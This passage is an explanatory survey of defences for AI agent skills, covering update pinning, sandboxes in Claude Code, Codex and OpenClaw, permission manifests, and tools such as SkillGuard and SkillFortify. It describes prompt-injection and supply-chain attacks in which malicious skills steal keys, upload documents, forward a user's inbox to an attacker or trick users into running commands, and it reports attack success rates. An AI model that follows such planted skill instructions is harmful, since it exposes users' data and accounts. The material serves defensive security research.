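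AIR submitted the skill to a well-known GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days, and advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner AIR tried had passed the skill because the file they read was harmless. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on company accounts, but nobody has independently confirmed that number, and AIR sells protection against such attacks. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the replacement page collected only users' email addresses. AIR writes that it "seized control" of the agents, but this describes what it could have done, such as using the page to tell them to download and run a script.

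Hoppe confirmed that the file was in the collection and pointed to the wrong address. That is enough to show how the attack gets past a pin, even without the 26,000 figure. The skill's hash did not change when AIR changed the page. In September, three months after AIR published its report, the file was still available on GitHub.

A publisher can avoid the problem by putting a copy of the documentation in the skill's "references" folder, where the commit hash covers it. Reviewers can require this for any page that tells the agent what to install. A skill that looks up current prices or news can't rely on a saved copy, so the host has to limit what the agent can do with what it reads.

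### What a sound update rule needs

The first requirement is for the host to check a hash of the files on the user's machine, after downloading them and before running anything. The registry can't do this for the user, as Plugin4Shell showed. Many registries calculate a hash for each file at publication, but most skill lockfiles record only a name and a version. If someone else takes over the name, the lockfile entry points to whatever they publish.

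Dependencies need the same treatment. Corelight tested this on five servers. It pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a hash-pinned lockfile, started it directly instead of through the launcher, and turned off update checks. The workstation started the five servers 457 times over the next two weeks, and every time the list of installed packages matched the one from installation day. Two weeks is a short test, but drift had previously appeared every couple of days.

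New versions should also reach users only after a delay. Some package managers for ordinary code now hold back releases for 24 to 72 hours, but few skill registries do. In the three-hour hijack example, a one-day delay would have protected all 100 machines if someone had noticed the hijack and the registry had withdrawn the release in that time. A delay doesn't stop patient attackers. Zenity's attackers and AIR both kept their skills harmless until they had many users, so a three-day delay would not have exposed either.

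When an update needs more access than the version before it, the user should have to agree again. A skill might ask for no secrets in its first release and for the user's cloud key in a minor update. Most hosts apply such a change silently, because they have recorded the user's approval against the skill's name. It also matters who can switch on automatic updates. GitHub has a sensible rule here: for marketplaces that a Copilot user has added, updates are automatic only if the user or the user's organisation chooses that, and a setting inside a project is ignored. Opening someone else's project therefore can't start automatic updates. (Plugins from GitHub's own built-in marketplace update automatically unless the user turns this off.)

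The last requirement is that a registry should be able to recall a version it learns is malicious, by telling hosts to stop running it and to warn everyone who has it. Many registries only list links to repositories, so they can only remove the link, which is why Zenity's warning ended with users deleting files by hand. Recall gives a registry considerable power over software on other people's machines, and scanners make mistakes, so a registry should be able to withdraw one version without removing the whole skill, and remove a skill without banning its author and hiding the author's other work.

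These measures slow updates, so frozen code becomes outdated. When Corelight froze one of its servers, 40 packages in the lockfile were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some important for security. Lagermann advises following the maintainers' recommendations on when to update. He has the servers he maintains checked for known vulnerabilities every night and releases any fix the next morning, with a list of changes. Few people who publish skills in their spare time will maintain them this closely.

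A waiting period worsens the conflict, because a user who waits three days for a security fix spends those days vulnerable to a flaw that attackers can now read about. Urgent fixes could skip the wait, but someone would have to read the changes first, because an attacker can call a malicious release an urgent fix. That review is manageable for an organisation with 50 approved skills but unrealistic for most people who install skills at home.

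## Sandboxing: limiting what a skill can reach

People who can't review every version of a skill can still limit the damage a bad one does by treating its code as hostile and running it in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses, processes and secrets the code can reach. A sandbox can stop an attack without detecting it. If a skill's script can't open the user's SSH keys, it can't steal them, whether the publisher put the malicious code in the first version, added it in an update or had the script download it.

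Permission rules, which the host checks before the agent uses a tool, are weaker than a sandbox because they depend on how the request looks. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* give the example of a rule that stops Claude Code's file-reading tool from opening the user's keys but doesn't stop a shell command from printing them. With a sandbox, the operating system applies the limits to the running program and every program it starts.

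### Four kinds of boundary

The lightest sandboxes run a program directly on the user's system and restrict it with rules. On Linux, the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices) can give a process its own namespace, a separate view of part of the computer. That view may leave out the user's home folder, and the process may have no network connection. Seccomp, a system-call filter, also limits which requests the process can make to the kernel. macOS, which has no namespaces, uses its Seatbelt framework to check each attempted access against a set of rules, such as one that allows writing only in a particular folder.

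Programs start almost as quickly as usual under such rules and can use the software already on the machine, but some don't work. Anthropic lists several that fail in Claude Code's sandbox, including Docker and most database clients, which ignore the proxy that the sandbox uses for network traffic. The usual remedy is to exempt the program, which then runs with the user's full access. For example, if a user exempts Docker Compose, which starts programs according to a settings file, the agent can edit that file and then run Docker Compose with it outside the sandbox.

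A container uses the same kernel features but gives the process its own set of files, called an image, with its own programs and libraries. The user then adds any folders the agent needs. Unlike with rules for the user's own disk, a sensitive folder that the user forgot about stays out of reach. However, the image must contain everything the skill uses. OpenClaw's default image lacks Node, a program that many JavaScript tools need. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, installing Node during container set-up requires network access, a writable system and the root account. A user in a hurry might therefore remove several protections to get one skill working, though building a custom image beforehand avoids this.

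A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Hostile code can escape from a container through a flaw in the kernel that the container shares with the host, but to escape from a virtual machine it generally needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. Running a second operating system takes extra time and memory, though stripped-down "microVMs" such as Firecracker reduce both.

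WebAssembly is a compact instruction format first developed for web browsers. A program in this format has no built-in way to open a file or a network connection. It can compute, use its own memory and call functions that the host supplies. Small programs start very quickly, but a programmer has to compile the tool for WebAssembly first. A typical skill script that calls other programs through the shell won't run in WebAssembly.

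| | What it shares with the host | Start-up | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process | Kernel, installed programs and any files the rules leave open | Milliseconds | Most programs run, but some network and system tools fail |
| Container | Kernel and any folders the user adds | Often under a second once the image is on disk | The image must contain what the skill needs |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, through the hypervisor, and any shared folders | Under a second for a microVM, longer for a full system | Runs most software for its own operating system, but not the user's desktop programs |
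| WebAssembly | The runtime and the functions the host supplies | Milliseconds for a small module | Needs tools compiled for it |

The start-up times are rough figures for each technology in general, not measurements of agents.

### Why file and network limits need each other

A sandbox has to limit both file access and network access, because each limit fails without the other. A script that can write only to the project folder but has an open internet connection can still read the user's SSH keys and send them out. A script that has no connection but can write anywhere can add a line to a file that the terminal runs when it opens. The next time the user opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic therefore advises users to check that an exception to one limit does not undo the other.

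The second problem can arise even in a folder the agent has to edit. A project may contain the host's own settings, including hooks. If a sandboxed script could change them, it could make the host run a command with the user's full access. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its settings, skills and hooks folders and to Git's hooks. Codex makes the equivalent folders read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

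Limits on reading are easier to forget. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Only the network limit then protects those credentials, and a command could send them out through a single approved address that accepts uploads.

The sandbox blocks direct network access, so commands inside it have to connect through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination against a list. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic, so the list controls where data goes but not what the data contains.

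Some exceptions defeat both limits at once. One example is access to Docker's control socket, a local connection that programs use to send Docker instructions on what to run. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command that can reach this socket effectively has access to the whole machine.

### Where to put the boundary

A sandbox can surround one command, one skill, one session or the whole agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox surrounds shell commands, which is how a skill's bundled scripts usually run. It does much less against harmful instructions, because the model can carry them out with tools that the sandbox doesn't cover. For example, an agent with a mail tool can follow an instruction to send a document to an attacker without running a shell command.

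A boundary around each skill would be more precise, since a calculator and a mail assistant need very different access. It is also difficult to build, because a skill's text enters the same context as everything else the model reads. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four agents and found that none deliberately separated skills in this way. One tool's output stays in the context and can influence the next tool call. They planted a skill that tried to read another skill's private log, and it succeeded on three of the agents. The test didn't apply to the fourth. They suggest giving each skill a fresh context with only the data and access it needs.

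Giving each session its own sandbox can stop a skill from leaving anything behind for later sessions, provided the host discards the sandbox afterwards. OpenClaw offers a container per session, but by default it uses one per agent, so a file that a skill leaves in the container may still be there in later sessions.

A boundary around the whole agent covers hooks, local MCP servers and file tools. Anthropic recommends it for anyone running Claude Code without permission prompts. However, a hostile skill is inside the same boundary as everything the agent needs, including any account the agent is logged in to. Users can combine the two levels by running a per-command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine.

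### What Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw isolate

The table gives each product's defaults for local use, according to its maker's documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | No |
| What it covers | Shell commands | Commands and built-in file operations | Commands and file tools |
| Where code can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | A separate workspace |
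| Network access | No addresses until approved | Off | Off |
| Main parts outside | File and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers | MCP servers, app connectors, browser control | Main process, native plugins, tools with elevated access |

(For Claude Code and OpenClaw, the rows on coverage, writing and network access apply once the user turns the sandbox on.)

The gap in Claude Code's sandbox matters most for plugins, because a plugin's hooks, local MCP servers, background monitors and language servers all run with the user's full access even when the sandbox is on. The sandbox could stop a skill's script from reaching the network while a hook from the same plugin sends data out.

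Claude Code also favours keeping the agent working. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing, commands run unsandboxed by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In the ordinary mode, the user must approve the retry unless an existing rule allows the command. Administrators can turn off both behaviours. On native Windows, there is no built-in sandbox.

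Codex has safer defaults. On a Mac, it refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Programs that a command starts, such as package managers and test runners, inherit its limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. MCP servers still run outside these limits. Datadog Security Labs found that once a user trusts a project, Codex starts the project's local MCP server before the user types anything. Vaughan (2026) reports on an independent blog about Codex that it leaves hooks out of packages in the shared Agent Plugins format. This closes one of the routes open in Claude Code.

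The cloud version of Codex separates setup from the agent's work. During setup, the environment has network access and any secrets the user has configured, so that it can download the project's libraries. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. This protects the secrets from a malicious skill that runs later, but a hijacked library that runs code during installation would still have access to both the secrets and the network.

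OpenClaw, the agent whose registry ClawHavoc attacked, has the weakest defaults. Its commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts, which OpenClaw calls an intentional choice for an assistant with one trusted operator. The documentation recommends sandboxing for anyone who needs a strong boundary, but it is off by default.

Sandboxing has no effect on native plugins because they run inside the Gateway, OpenClaw's main process, which always stays outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* states that a malicious native plugin can run any code in that process. The maintainers treat this as part of the design, and a security advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), describes plugins as trusted code. Packages in the other plugin formats OpenClaw accepts are safer because OpenClaw currently treats them as content, mostly skills, and doesn't load their code into the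 Gateway.

### IronClaw and NemoClaw

IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation of OpenClaw, runs individual tools in WebAssembly. These tools can reach the workspace and a list of allowed web addresses. Tools from an MCP server don't run in WebAssembly, so they lack this protection.

NemoClaw, released in March 2026, leaves OpenClaw's code unchanged and puts the whole agent in a container behind a gateway that filters its network traffic. According to NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026), the image also has no compilers or network-probing tools, the agent's home folder is read-only, and the set-up filters out sensitive environment variables from the user's machine.

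Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on both OpenClaw and Nanobot, an assistant with a deliberately small code base. They reset each agent's virtual machine before every test and monitored the kernel to see whether the attack had actually changed a file or sent data. They counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked. They mostly kept the recommended default settings, which left OpenClaw without a sandbox, but they turned on Nanobot's sandbox.

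| Successful attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 attacks | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| The 5 aimed at the agent's code, settings and secrets | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The 5 that began with a malicious skill | 5 | 0 (4 did not apply) | 4 (1 did not apply) | 5 |

OpenClaw and NemoClaw offer the clearest comparison because they run the same agent. NemoClaw's container stopped attackers from overwriting the agent's code, changing its settings, reading environment variables and stealing credentials. Its gateway also stopped the agent from fetching an arbitrary web page, which none of the other three systems prevented. These are the study's most important results for a user worried about a script that steals keys.

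NemoClaw protects the user's machine from the agent much better than it protects the agent from its skills. All five attacks that began with a malicious skill still worked. For instance, the skill could alter the agent's memory and read another skill's log. These attacks did not have to cross the outer boundary because their targets were inside it.

None of the five skill attacks succeeded against IronClaw, but it only had to block one, which tried to slip extra commands into a tool call. The other four did not apply, partly because IronClaw has fewer features. Despite its list of allowed addresses, an attacker could still get the agent to fetch an arbitrary page. Pirch and colleagues argue that a sandbox protects fully only if every relevant action passes through it.

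All four agents let an attacker read another user's conversations and send messages to people who had not contacted the agent. A filter on network addresses does little to stop these messages, because an assistant on a chat service needs to reach that service. The host would have to control which people the agent may message.

The main tests used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5. In repeat tests of IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, most of the attacks still worked, though some needed different wording. The agent's design therefore mattered more than which of these models it used.

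### A session policy against a key-stealing script

For example, a developer might use a sandboxed agent to update a small web app. The agent can write to the project folder but can't read the rest of the home directory. It can reach three addresses: the model provider, a public package registry and the site that hosts the project's code. Its files and environment variables contain no passwords or keys. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the key for the model provider, and the developer uploads finished changes personally.

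OpenAI's documentation has a profile that nearly matches the file part of this policy. It blocks access to the whole disk, then restores access to the system folders that common tools need and makes the project writable. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks reading in the shell sandbox does not apply to the separate file-reading tool, so the developer would need to restrict both. Running the whole agent in a container that holds only the project is simpler, and the container also restricts hooks and local MCP servers.

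Now suppose one of the installed skills has a script that looks for SSH keys and cloud credentials and sends them to its publisher. The keys are not in the container, the environment variables are empty of secrets, and the proxy refuses a connection to the publisher's server. The math-calculator skill's reverse shell would fail for the same reason. But the script can still do a good deal:

- It can read everything in the project, including unreleased code, customer records in test data and any password that someone left in a settings file. OpenAI's profiles can block files by name, such as the ".env" files where developers often keep keys, but a key pasted into ordinary source code would remain readable.
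- It can try to send what it finds to an approved address. Package registries and code-hosting sites accept uploads from the public, so the list leaves some ways out.
- It can change the project. OpenAI warns that people or tools may later run altered scripts outside the sandbox. If the developer's tests or the company's deployment system run the altered code, it may then have the very keys that the sandbox hid.
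- Its output goes back to the model, so it can print a message claiming that set-up is incomplete and that the user must paste a command into a terminal. ClawHavoc used much the same trick, and the sandbox has no control over that terminal.
- It can delete or encrypt the project, or use the proxy to make requests to the model provider at the developer's expense.

Changes to the project are probably the most dangerous item, because they can undo the rest of the policy. The developer should review them before running the new code elsewhere, and keep a copy of the project that the agent can't reach. Build scripts and deployment settings can be read-only if the task doesn't involve them. Removing real customer data from the project also keeps the script from leaking it.

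Even with these gaps, the policy greatly reduces the harm. Without a sandbox, the script could use the developer's keys to log in to other servers, read every other project on the laptop and install software that remains after the session ends. Under the policy, the immediate loss is mostly confined to one project and whatever can be learned from its data.

### Does a strict sandbox defeat the purpose?

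The session policy above may work only because programming is an unusually self-contained job. People install personal assistants such as OpenClaw to read mail, find files and use accounts, and the same limits could prevent all of these tasks.

The objection applies to the agent as a whole but not to every skill. A calculator skill doesn't need access to mail, and a skill that summarises documents rarely needs to send anything. Pirch and colleagues make the same point about weather and spreadsheet skills. A user who wants help with both mail and code can also use separate sessions and leave the mail account out of the one that runs unfamiliar skills. This is less convenient than using one assistant for everything, and some tasks need mail and code together.

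Much of a skill's value can also come from its instructions rather than from wide access. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which carefully chosen skills raised the share of tasks that agents completed by an average of 16.2 percentage points. This result shows that skills can be useful for the procedures they teach, though it doesn't show how the same skills would perform in a strict sandbox.

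A sandbox can also make an agent more convenient. If the operating system limits what commands can do, the user doesn't need to approve each one. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI systems, reports that permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing of Claude Code's sandbox. That figure doesn't measure safety, and fewer prompts are an improvement only if the sandbox's limits are sound.

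It is less clear how much function sandboxing takes away. Pirch and colleagues tested attacks rather than ordinary tasks, so their results don't show how much useful work each agent could still do. Anthropic's list of incompatible programs shows that sandboxing does limit developers who use Docker or databases every day. OpenAI logs how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts its own staff and uses the logs to find settings that need adjusting.

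Some access can also be temporary. OpenClaw's cloud workers, which run an agent's tasks on remote machines, receive per-job credentials that expire after ten minutes. They hold no lasting keys to GitHub or cloud services. A thief would have little time to use a stolen credential, but a hostile skill could still misuse it during the job.

Limiting what a skill can reach does not stop it from misusing sensitive access that it needs for its stated purpose. The email skill that Liu and colleagues found, which copied the attacker on the user's messages, would work in any sandbox that let it send mail. Restricting network addresses would not help, because a message copied to the attacker goes through the same mail server as a legitimate one. To stop it, something outside the skill has to check the recipients before the message is sent.

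## Permission manifests and user approval

A sandbox enforces a policy that someone has to write. The developer in the web app example could write one because the job needed one folder and three addresses. Someone who installs a mail assistant, a chart maker and a travel planner needs a different policy for each, and usually can't tell what each one requires. The publisher knows, but may be the attacker. A permission manifest is a machine-readable list of the resources the publisher says a skill needs. It uses the publisher's knowledge without relying on the publisher's honesty, but only if someone else decides what to grant and the host enforces that decision.

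### The allowed-tools field

The Agent Skills format has one field that looks like a manifest, "allowed-tools", where an author can list tools by name. The specification's example includes the file-reading tool and any shell command that begins with "git". According to the specification, the listed tools are pre-approved, but support for the field may vary between agents. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the field as an example of how under-specified the format was.

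Hosts interpret the tool list differently. Claude Code approves the listed tools in advance and leaves every other tool available under the usual rules. In Docker, a field with almost the same name restricts which of the parent agent's tools a skill inherits when it runs as a separate sub-agent. Other hosts treat the list as advice or don't read it. Listing only the file-reading tool may therefore restrict a skill to that tool in one host, but only let it use the tool without a prompt in another.

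Claude Code also has a "disallowed-tools" field, which does remove tools while a skill is active. It isn't part of the standard, and according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, uploading a skill that contains it to claude.ai fails. The skill's author fills in this field too, so it offers little protection against a hostile author. Anthropic suggests using it to stop a background skill from calling the tool that asks the user questions. Liu and colleagues found a malicious Slack skill that banned the agent from using that same tool.

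Even a strictly enforced list of tools would be too coarse. *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell*, by grith, which sells a security proxy for coding agents, points out that permission to read doesn't specify which folders. Permission to run git doesn't specify which repository, remote server or credentials. A git command can display a project's history or upload the whole project to a server named in the command.

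Few skill authors declare which tools their skills use. *Beyond Maliciousness* examined 6,309 listings from ClawHub and SkillsMP, 6,061 of which had readable headers. Only 770 of these (12.7%) declared any tools, and 59% of the declarations covered less than the skill appeared able to do. By contrast, earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills found developers requesting more permissions than they needed. The researchers attribute the difference to enforcement, since a phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, whereas a skill can use tools its author never listed.

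The 59% figure is not evidence of widespread deceit. In Claude Code, leaving a tool off the list is the cautious choice, because it leaves the decision to the user. The researchers also relied on a language model to infer what each skill could do. Half the listings seemed able to run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in a test run. The figure does suggest that many skills would stop working if hosts started treating the existing lists as limits. Authors would then have a reason to request more access than they need, as phone app developers did.

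### What a usable manifest would state

A usable manifest would name resources as well as tools. In grith's sketch, a skill may read the project's source code, write to one output folder, run Python and git, contact X's servers at one address, and use one access token. Each entry is specific enough for a host to enforce and for a reviewer to question.

The sketch also includes rules for the host. The manifest is a request, so the host grants no more than the user's policy allows. Any program the skill starts has the same limits, since otherwise a skill allowed to start Python could do anything Python can do. The host refuses any access the manifest doesn't list, and logs what the skill attempted. An author could then test each release against its manifest, and a host could ask for consent again whenever permissions were added.

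A fixed list still can't adapt to the task. *SkillScope* (2026) makes the point that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. For example, a reporting skill needs to upload files when the user wants to publish a report, but not when the user wants a summary. A manifest that covers both tasks permits uploads during both. (A host can avoid part of this problem by giving the skill a reference to the one file the user chose, instead of checking requests against a list.)

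A model could write a narrower permission list for each task, but models aren't yet good at this. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents frequently left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't. In another benchmark the paper cites, models tended to give their sub-agents too much access to the workspace.

### SkillGuard: checking each tool call

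*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a manifest and a program that enforces it while the agent works. Each entry names a capability, such as reading files or posting data to the web, and whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also set conditions, such as allowing writes only inside the project folder. The capability names are the same on every host, so one manifest can work in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI even though their tools have different names.

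SkillGuard runs as a hook before each tool call. It translates the call into a capability and checks it against the session's policy, which combines the workspace's default rules, the skill's manifest and any approvals the user has given. If SkillGuard prompts the user, they can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it. A session approval keeps the original conditions, so approving writes to the project doesn't allow writes to the rest of the disk.

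Shell commands need another step because one command can do many things. A small agent with read-only access examines the command and any scripts it refers to, and lists the capabilities they require. SkillGuard checks each of these against the policy and blocks the command if the analysis fails. The analysis relies on a language model reading possibly hostile code, so it is less dependable than the policy check.

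The paper's main example is a version of the backup instruction from *Skill-Inject*. A skill for editing Word documents tells the agent to run a backup script, which uploads the document to an attacker. The small agent finds that the script posts data to the web. SkillGuard blocks the script because the skill's manifest doesn't include that capability. Nobody has to work out who owns the server, because a document editor doesn't need to upload anything.

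Pan and colleagues tested their predefined vocabulary on 1,260 skills from all 63 categories on SkillsMP to see whether it was broad enough. They found explicit instructions to use a resource in 784 of the skills, with 1,408 mentions in total. The vocabulary covered all but one of the mentions. This shows that the manifest can be used to specify the resources that skills use, but not that the resulting limits would be tight.

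They then tested SkillGuard on 50 cases from *Skill-Inject*, each with one attack blended into the skill's instructions and one inserted bluntly. The table gives the rates without and with SkillGuard. The task completion rates cover only the runs with blended attacks.

| Host and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Blunt attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
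| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The net loss in completed tasks was all on Codex, which completed 32 of 41 tasks with SkillGuard, down from 40 without it. Pan and colleagues suggest that the manifests lacked permissions some of those tasks needed. Every run used a poisoned skill, so the test didn't measure how often SkillGuard raises false alarms on clean ones.

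Token use rose 24.7% on average. Average running time nearly doubled on Codex and rose 42% on Gemini CLI because both agents tended to retry after a refusal. Running time fell 43% on Claude Code, which tended to stop.

These results depend on honest manifests. Two of the researchers wrote them after studying the clean version of each skill. A malicious publisher would write the manifest too, and could simply declare that the document editor needs to post data to the web. The test better represents a company whose own reviewers write the manifests, or an attacker who can change a skill but not its manifest. (The manifests contained 171 entries, an average of 7.4 each, which implies about 23 manifests. *Skill-Inject* has 23 skills, so the 50 cases were probably not 50 different skills.)

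In testing, the researchers automatically approved every request declared in the manifest, and SkillGuard blocked undeclared ones. They call the results a lower bound on SkillGuard's effectiveness, since a real user might refuse some declared requests. But the paper's design has SkillGuard ask the user about undeclared actions. A user who allowed these would let through attacks that the test blocked, so real results could be worse.

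Many of the attacks that got through used permissions the skill legitimately needed. One was an instruction for an email skill to forward the whole inbox to another email address "for monitoring", which required only the permissions the skill used for ordinary mail. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting skills to particular web addresses, which would block uploads to an unknown server but not the forwarded mail.

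### SkillFortify: checking before installation

SkillGuard checks a skill's actions as they happen. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, instead tries to prove before installation that a skill will stay within its manifest. His tool, SkillFortify, describes each permission as a pair (*r*, *ℓ*) of resource type and access level. The eight resource types are files, network, environment variables, shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and databases. The access levels are none, read, write and admin, and each includes the ones below it.

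A currency converter that looks up exchange rates might declare only (network, read). SkillFortify searches the skill for web addresses, shell commands, file operations and similar signs of access. Each sign sets a minimum level for some resource. A web address implies at least (network, read), while a request that posts data implies (network, write). If the converter contains such a request, its inferred level is higher than its declared level, and SkillFortify reports a violation. A skill passes if inferred(*r*) ≤ declared(*r*) for every resource *r*.

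Bhardwaj's soundness theorem is that a skill with no violations never exceeds its declared access. The proof requires that actual access never exceeds inferred access and that inferred access doesn't exceed declared access. SkillFortify checks the second condition for each skill. The first depends on the tool detecting everything the skill does.

That is a demanding assumption, and Bhardwaj limits the theorem to operations the tool can extract from the skill's text. A script's author can therefore put a command outside the theorem's scope by having the script assemble it at run time. The theorem also doesn't cover addresses the script reads from a file or code it downloads later. It excludes the effects of natural-language instructions, and so attacks on the instruction path, because no analysis of the text can determine what a model will do after reading it.

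The pairs are also very broad. A skill with (files, read) may read both the PDF it is working on and the user's SSH keys. Tool names have the same weakness. SkillFortify also does not yet enforce the pairs while a skill runs. Bhardwaj describes a sandbox that would enforce them but leaves building it to future work.

He tested the tool on 540 generated examples, half of them malicious, divided equally among Claude Code skills, OpenClaw skills and MCP server configurations. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious examples (92.6%) and raised no false alarms on the 270 harmless ones, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.4%. The whole scan took about 0.3 seconds. The 20 misses included four of the eight skills with lookalike names and all eight that exploited a clash between public and private package names. Detecting those requires a list of legitimate names to compare against.

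The test provides little evidence about the value of the theorem. SkillFortify counted an example as malicious if it produced any finding of medium severity or above, and pattern matching accounted for all 250 detections. Data-flow analysis added none, which Bhardwaj reports as a negative result. The harmless examples were also unusually easy to classify because he generated them to contain nothing malicious. Real skills often run other programs and use the network.

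SkillFortify could still help catch honest mistakes, such as a script that posts data when its author declared only read access, but it can't give users a reason to trust a hostile author.

### What a person can judge

Many permission systems leave the difficult cases to the user. In the SkillsMP sample, Pan and colleagues put about three-quarters of the permissions they graded in their "dangerous" or "system" categories. If a host asked about every such action, a user might see dozens of prompts a day. Nearly all would be for harmless actions, so a user who clicked "allow" without reading would rarely be wrong, but could let an attack through with a single click.

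Reading approval prompts may not help users much, since a request to run calculate.py looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the script. A manifest could make the decision easier by allowing warnings such as "This calculator is requesting internet access, which its manifest doesn't mention." Users can act on that without knowing any code.

Skill authors can also remove approval prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a skill that uses allowed-tools to pre-approve its own bundled chart-drawing script. The rule matches only the text of the command, so an altered script at the same location would still run without a prompt. Consent given at installation has a similar weakness, because most hosts carry it over to later versions.

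### Asking only about unverified behaviour

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that hosts distrust even signed skills by default. Asking users about every risky action from every skill would produce so many prompts that people would approve them automatically. The host would therefore prompt less often for skills verified in a separate check before the session starts.

The proposal distinguishes actions the host can undo by itself from those it can't. An edit the host holds in memory before saving is reversible, while sending an email or making a payment is not. Reversible actions don't need a prompt at any level. The table shows what happens with irreversible actions.

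| Verification level | What it requires | Treatment of irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing; this is the default | The host asks every time, even if the manifest lists the action |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its manifest | The host asks only about actions outside the manifest |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents prompted to be destructive | As for declared, but the host also compares its log with actual changes and ends the session if they differ |
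| Formal | A machine-checked proof that the skill stays within its manifest | As for tested |

Metere describes the formal level as aspirational. The paper is inconsistent about undeclared actions. In one passage, the host refuses them outright instead of asking. The manifest is more precise than SkillFortify's pairs because it names specific targets, such as a network address, a folder or a payment amount. The agent can't raise a skill's level or edit the skill during a session without approval, and a changed skill needs verifying again.

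The comparison at the tested level checks the actual changes to a set of files against the actions that the host's log records as approved and completed. The two must match in operation and target. A mismatch can reveal an action that bypassed approval, a false log entry, an action that silently failed or a change to the wrong file. The comparison can't detect harmful content written to the right file, or data that a skill reads and secretly sends out.

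In Metere's 27,000 simulations, this comparison raised no false alarms in the clean runs and caught every planted fault. However, the faults were of the four kinds it detects by definition, so the result confirms only that the software works as designed.

In a second experiment, ten models wrote 9,724 requests for an agent system to handle, about half of them hostile. An unprotected system blocked none of the hostile requests, while Metere's open-source system, which combines the comparison with a scanner for data leaks, caught 76.3% of them with no false alarms. Adding a behavioural monitor raised the detection rate to 80.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. Metere says the misses were requests that the models had failed to make harmful.

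Neither experiment tested the central claim about people, because neither involved users or compared decisions made under this scheme with those under ordinary prompts. It is plausible that people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but Metere argues for this without measuring it. Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the system in the experiments.

Verification could even remove a useful prompt. An email skill has to declare that it sends mail, but it usually can't list every recipient in advance. If a reviewer overlooked an instruction to copy in the attacker, a skill at the declared or tested level could send those messages without asking. The log would match what happened, because the host approved and sent the messages. The host should still ask before such a skill emails someone new, and show the full list of recipients, because most users can tell whether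 a stranger's address belongs there.

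## Inversion of control: the host performs every access

A host can check an email's recipients only if the skill can't send the email by itself. The simplest way to ensure this is to have only the host hold the mail account. The skill requests a message, and the host decides whether to allow it, sends it if so, and reports the result.

This design is a form of inversion of control, a term from software engineering. A programmer who uses a library writes the main program and calls the library as needed. A framework instead runs the main program and calls the programmer's code at set moments, such as when someone clicks a button. With skills, the host acts as the framework and calls the skill's code. That code starts with no access to files, networks or accounts, and can affect the outside world only through requests to the host. Security specialists more often call this mediation, brokering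 or capability-based security.

### Capabilities

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), a paper about computers that run several people's programs at once. In their design, the supervisor, which we would now call the kernel, keeps a list for each running program. Every entry points to one resource and specifies what the program may do with it. The program refers to an entry by its position in the list. It can't edit the list, so it can't refer to a resource that nobody has given it.

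Mark Miller applied the same idea inside programming languages, most fully in his thesis *Robust Composition* (2006). In an object-capability system, a reference to an object is also the permission to use it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the code-scanning vendor Semgrep, lists three ways code can get a reference: creating the object, receiving the reference from code that already has it, or starting out with it. Knowing a file's name doesn't give code access to the file. Hardy's compiler would have received a capability for the statistics file from the company and one for the debugging output from the user. The user couldn't have passed it a capability for the billing file, because the user didn't have one.

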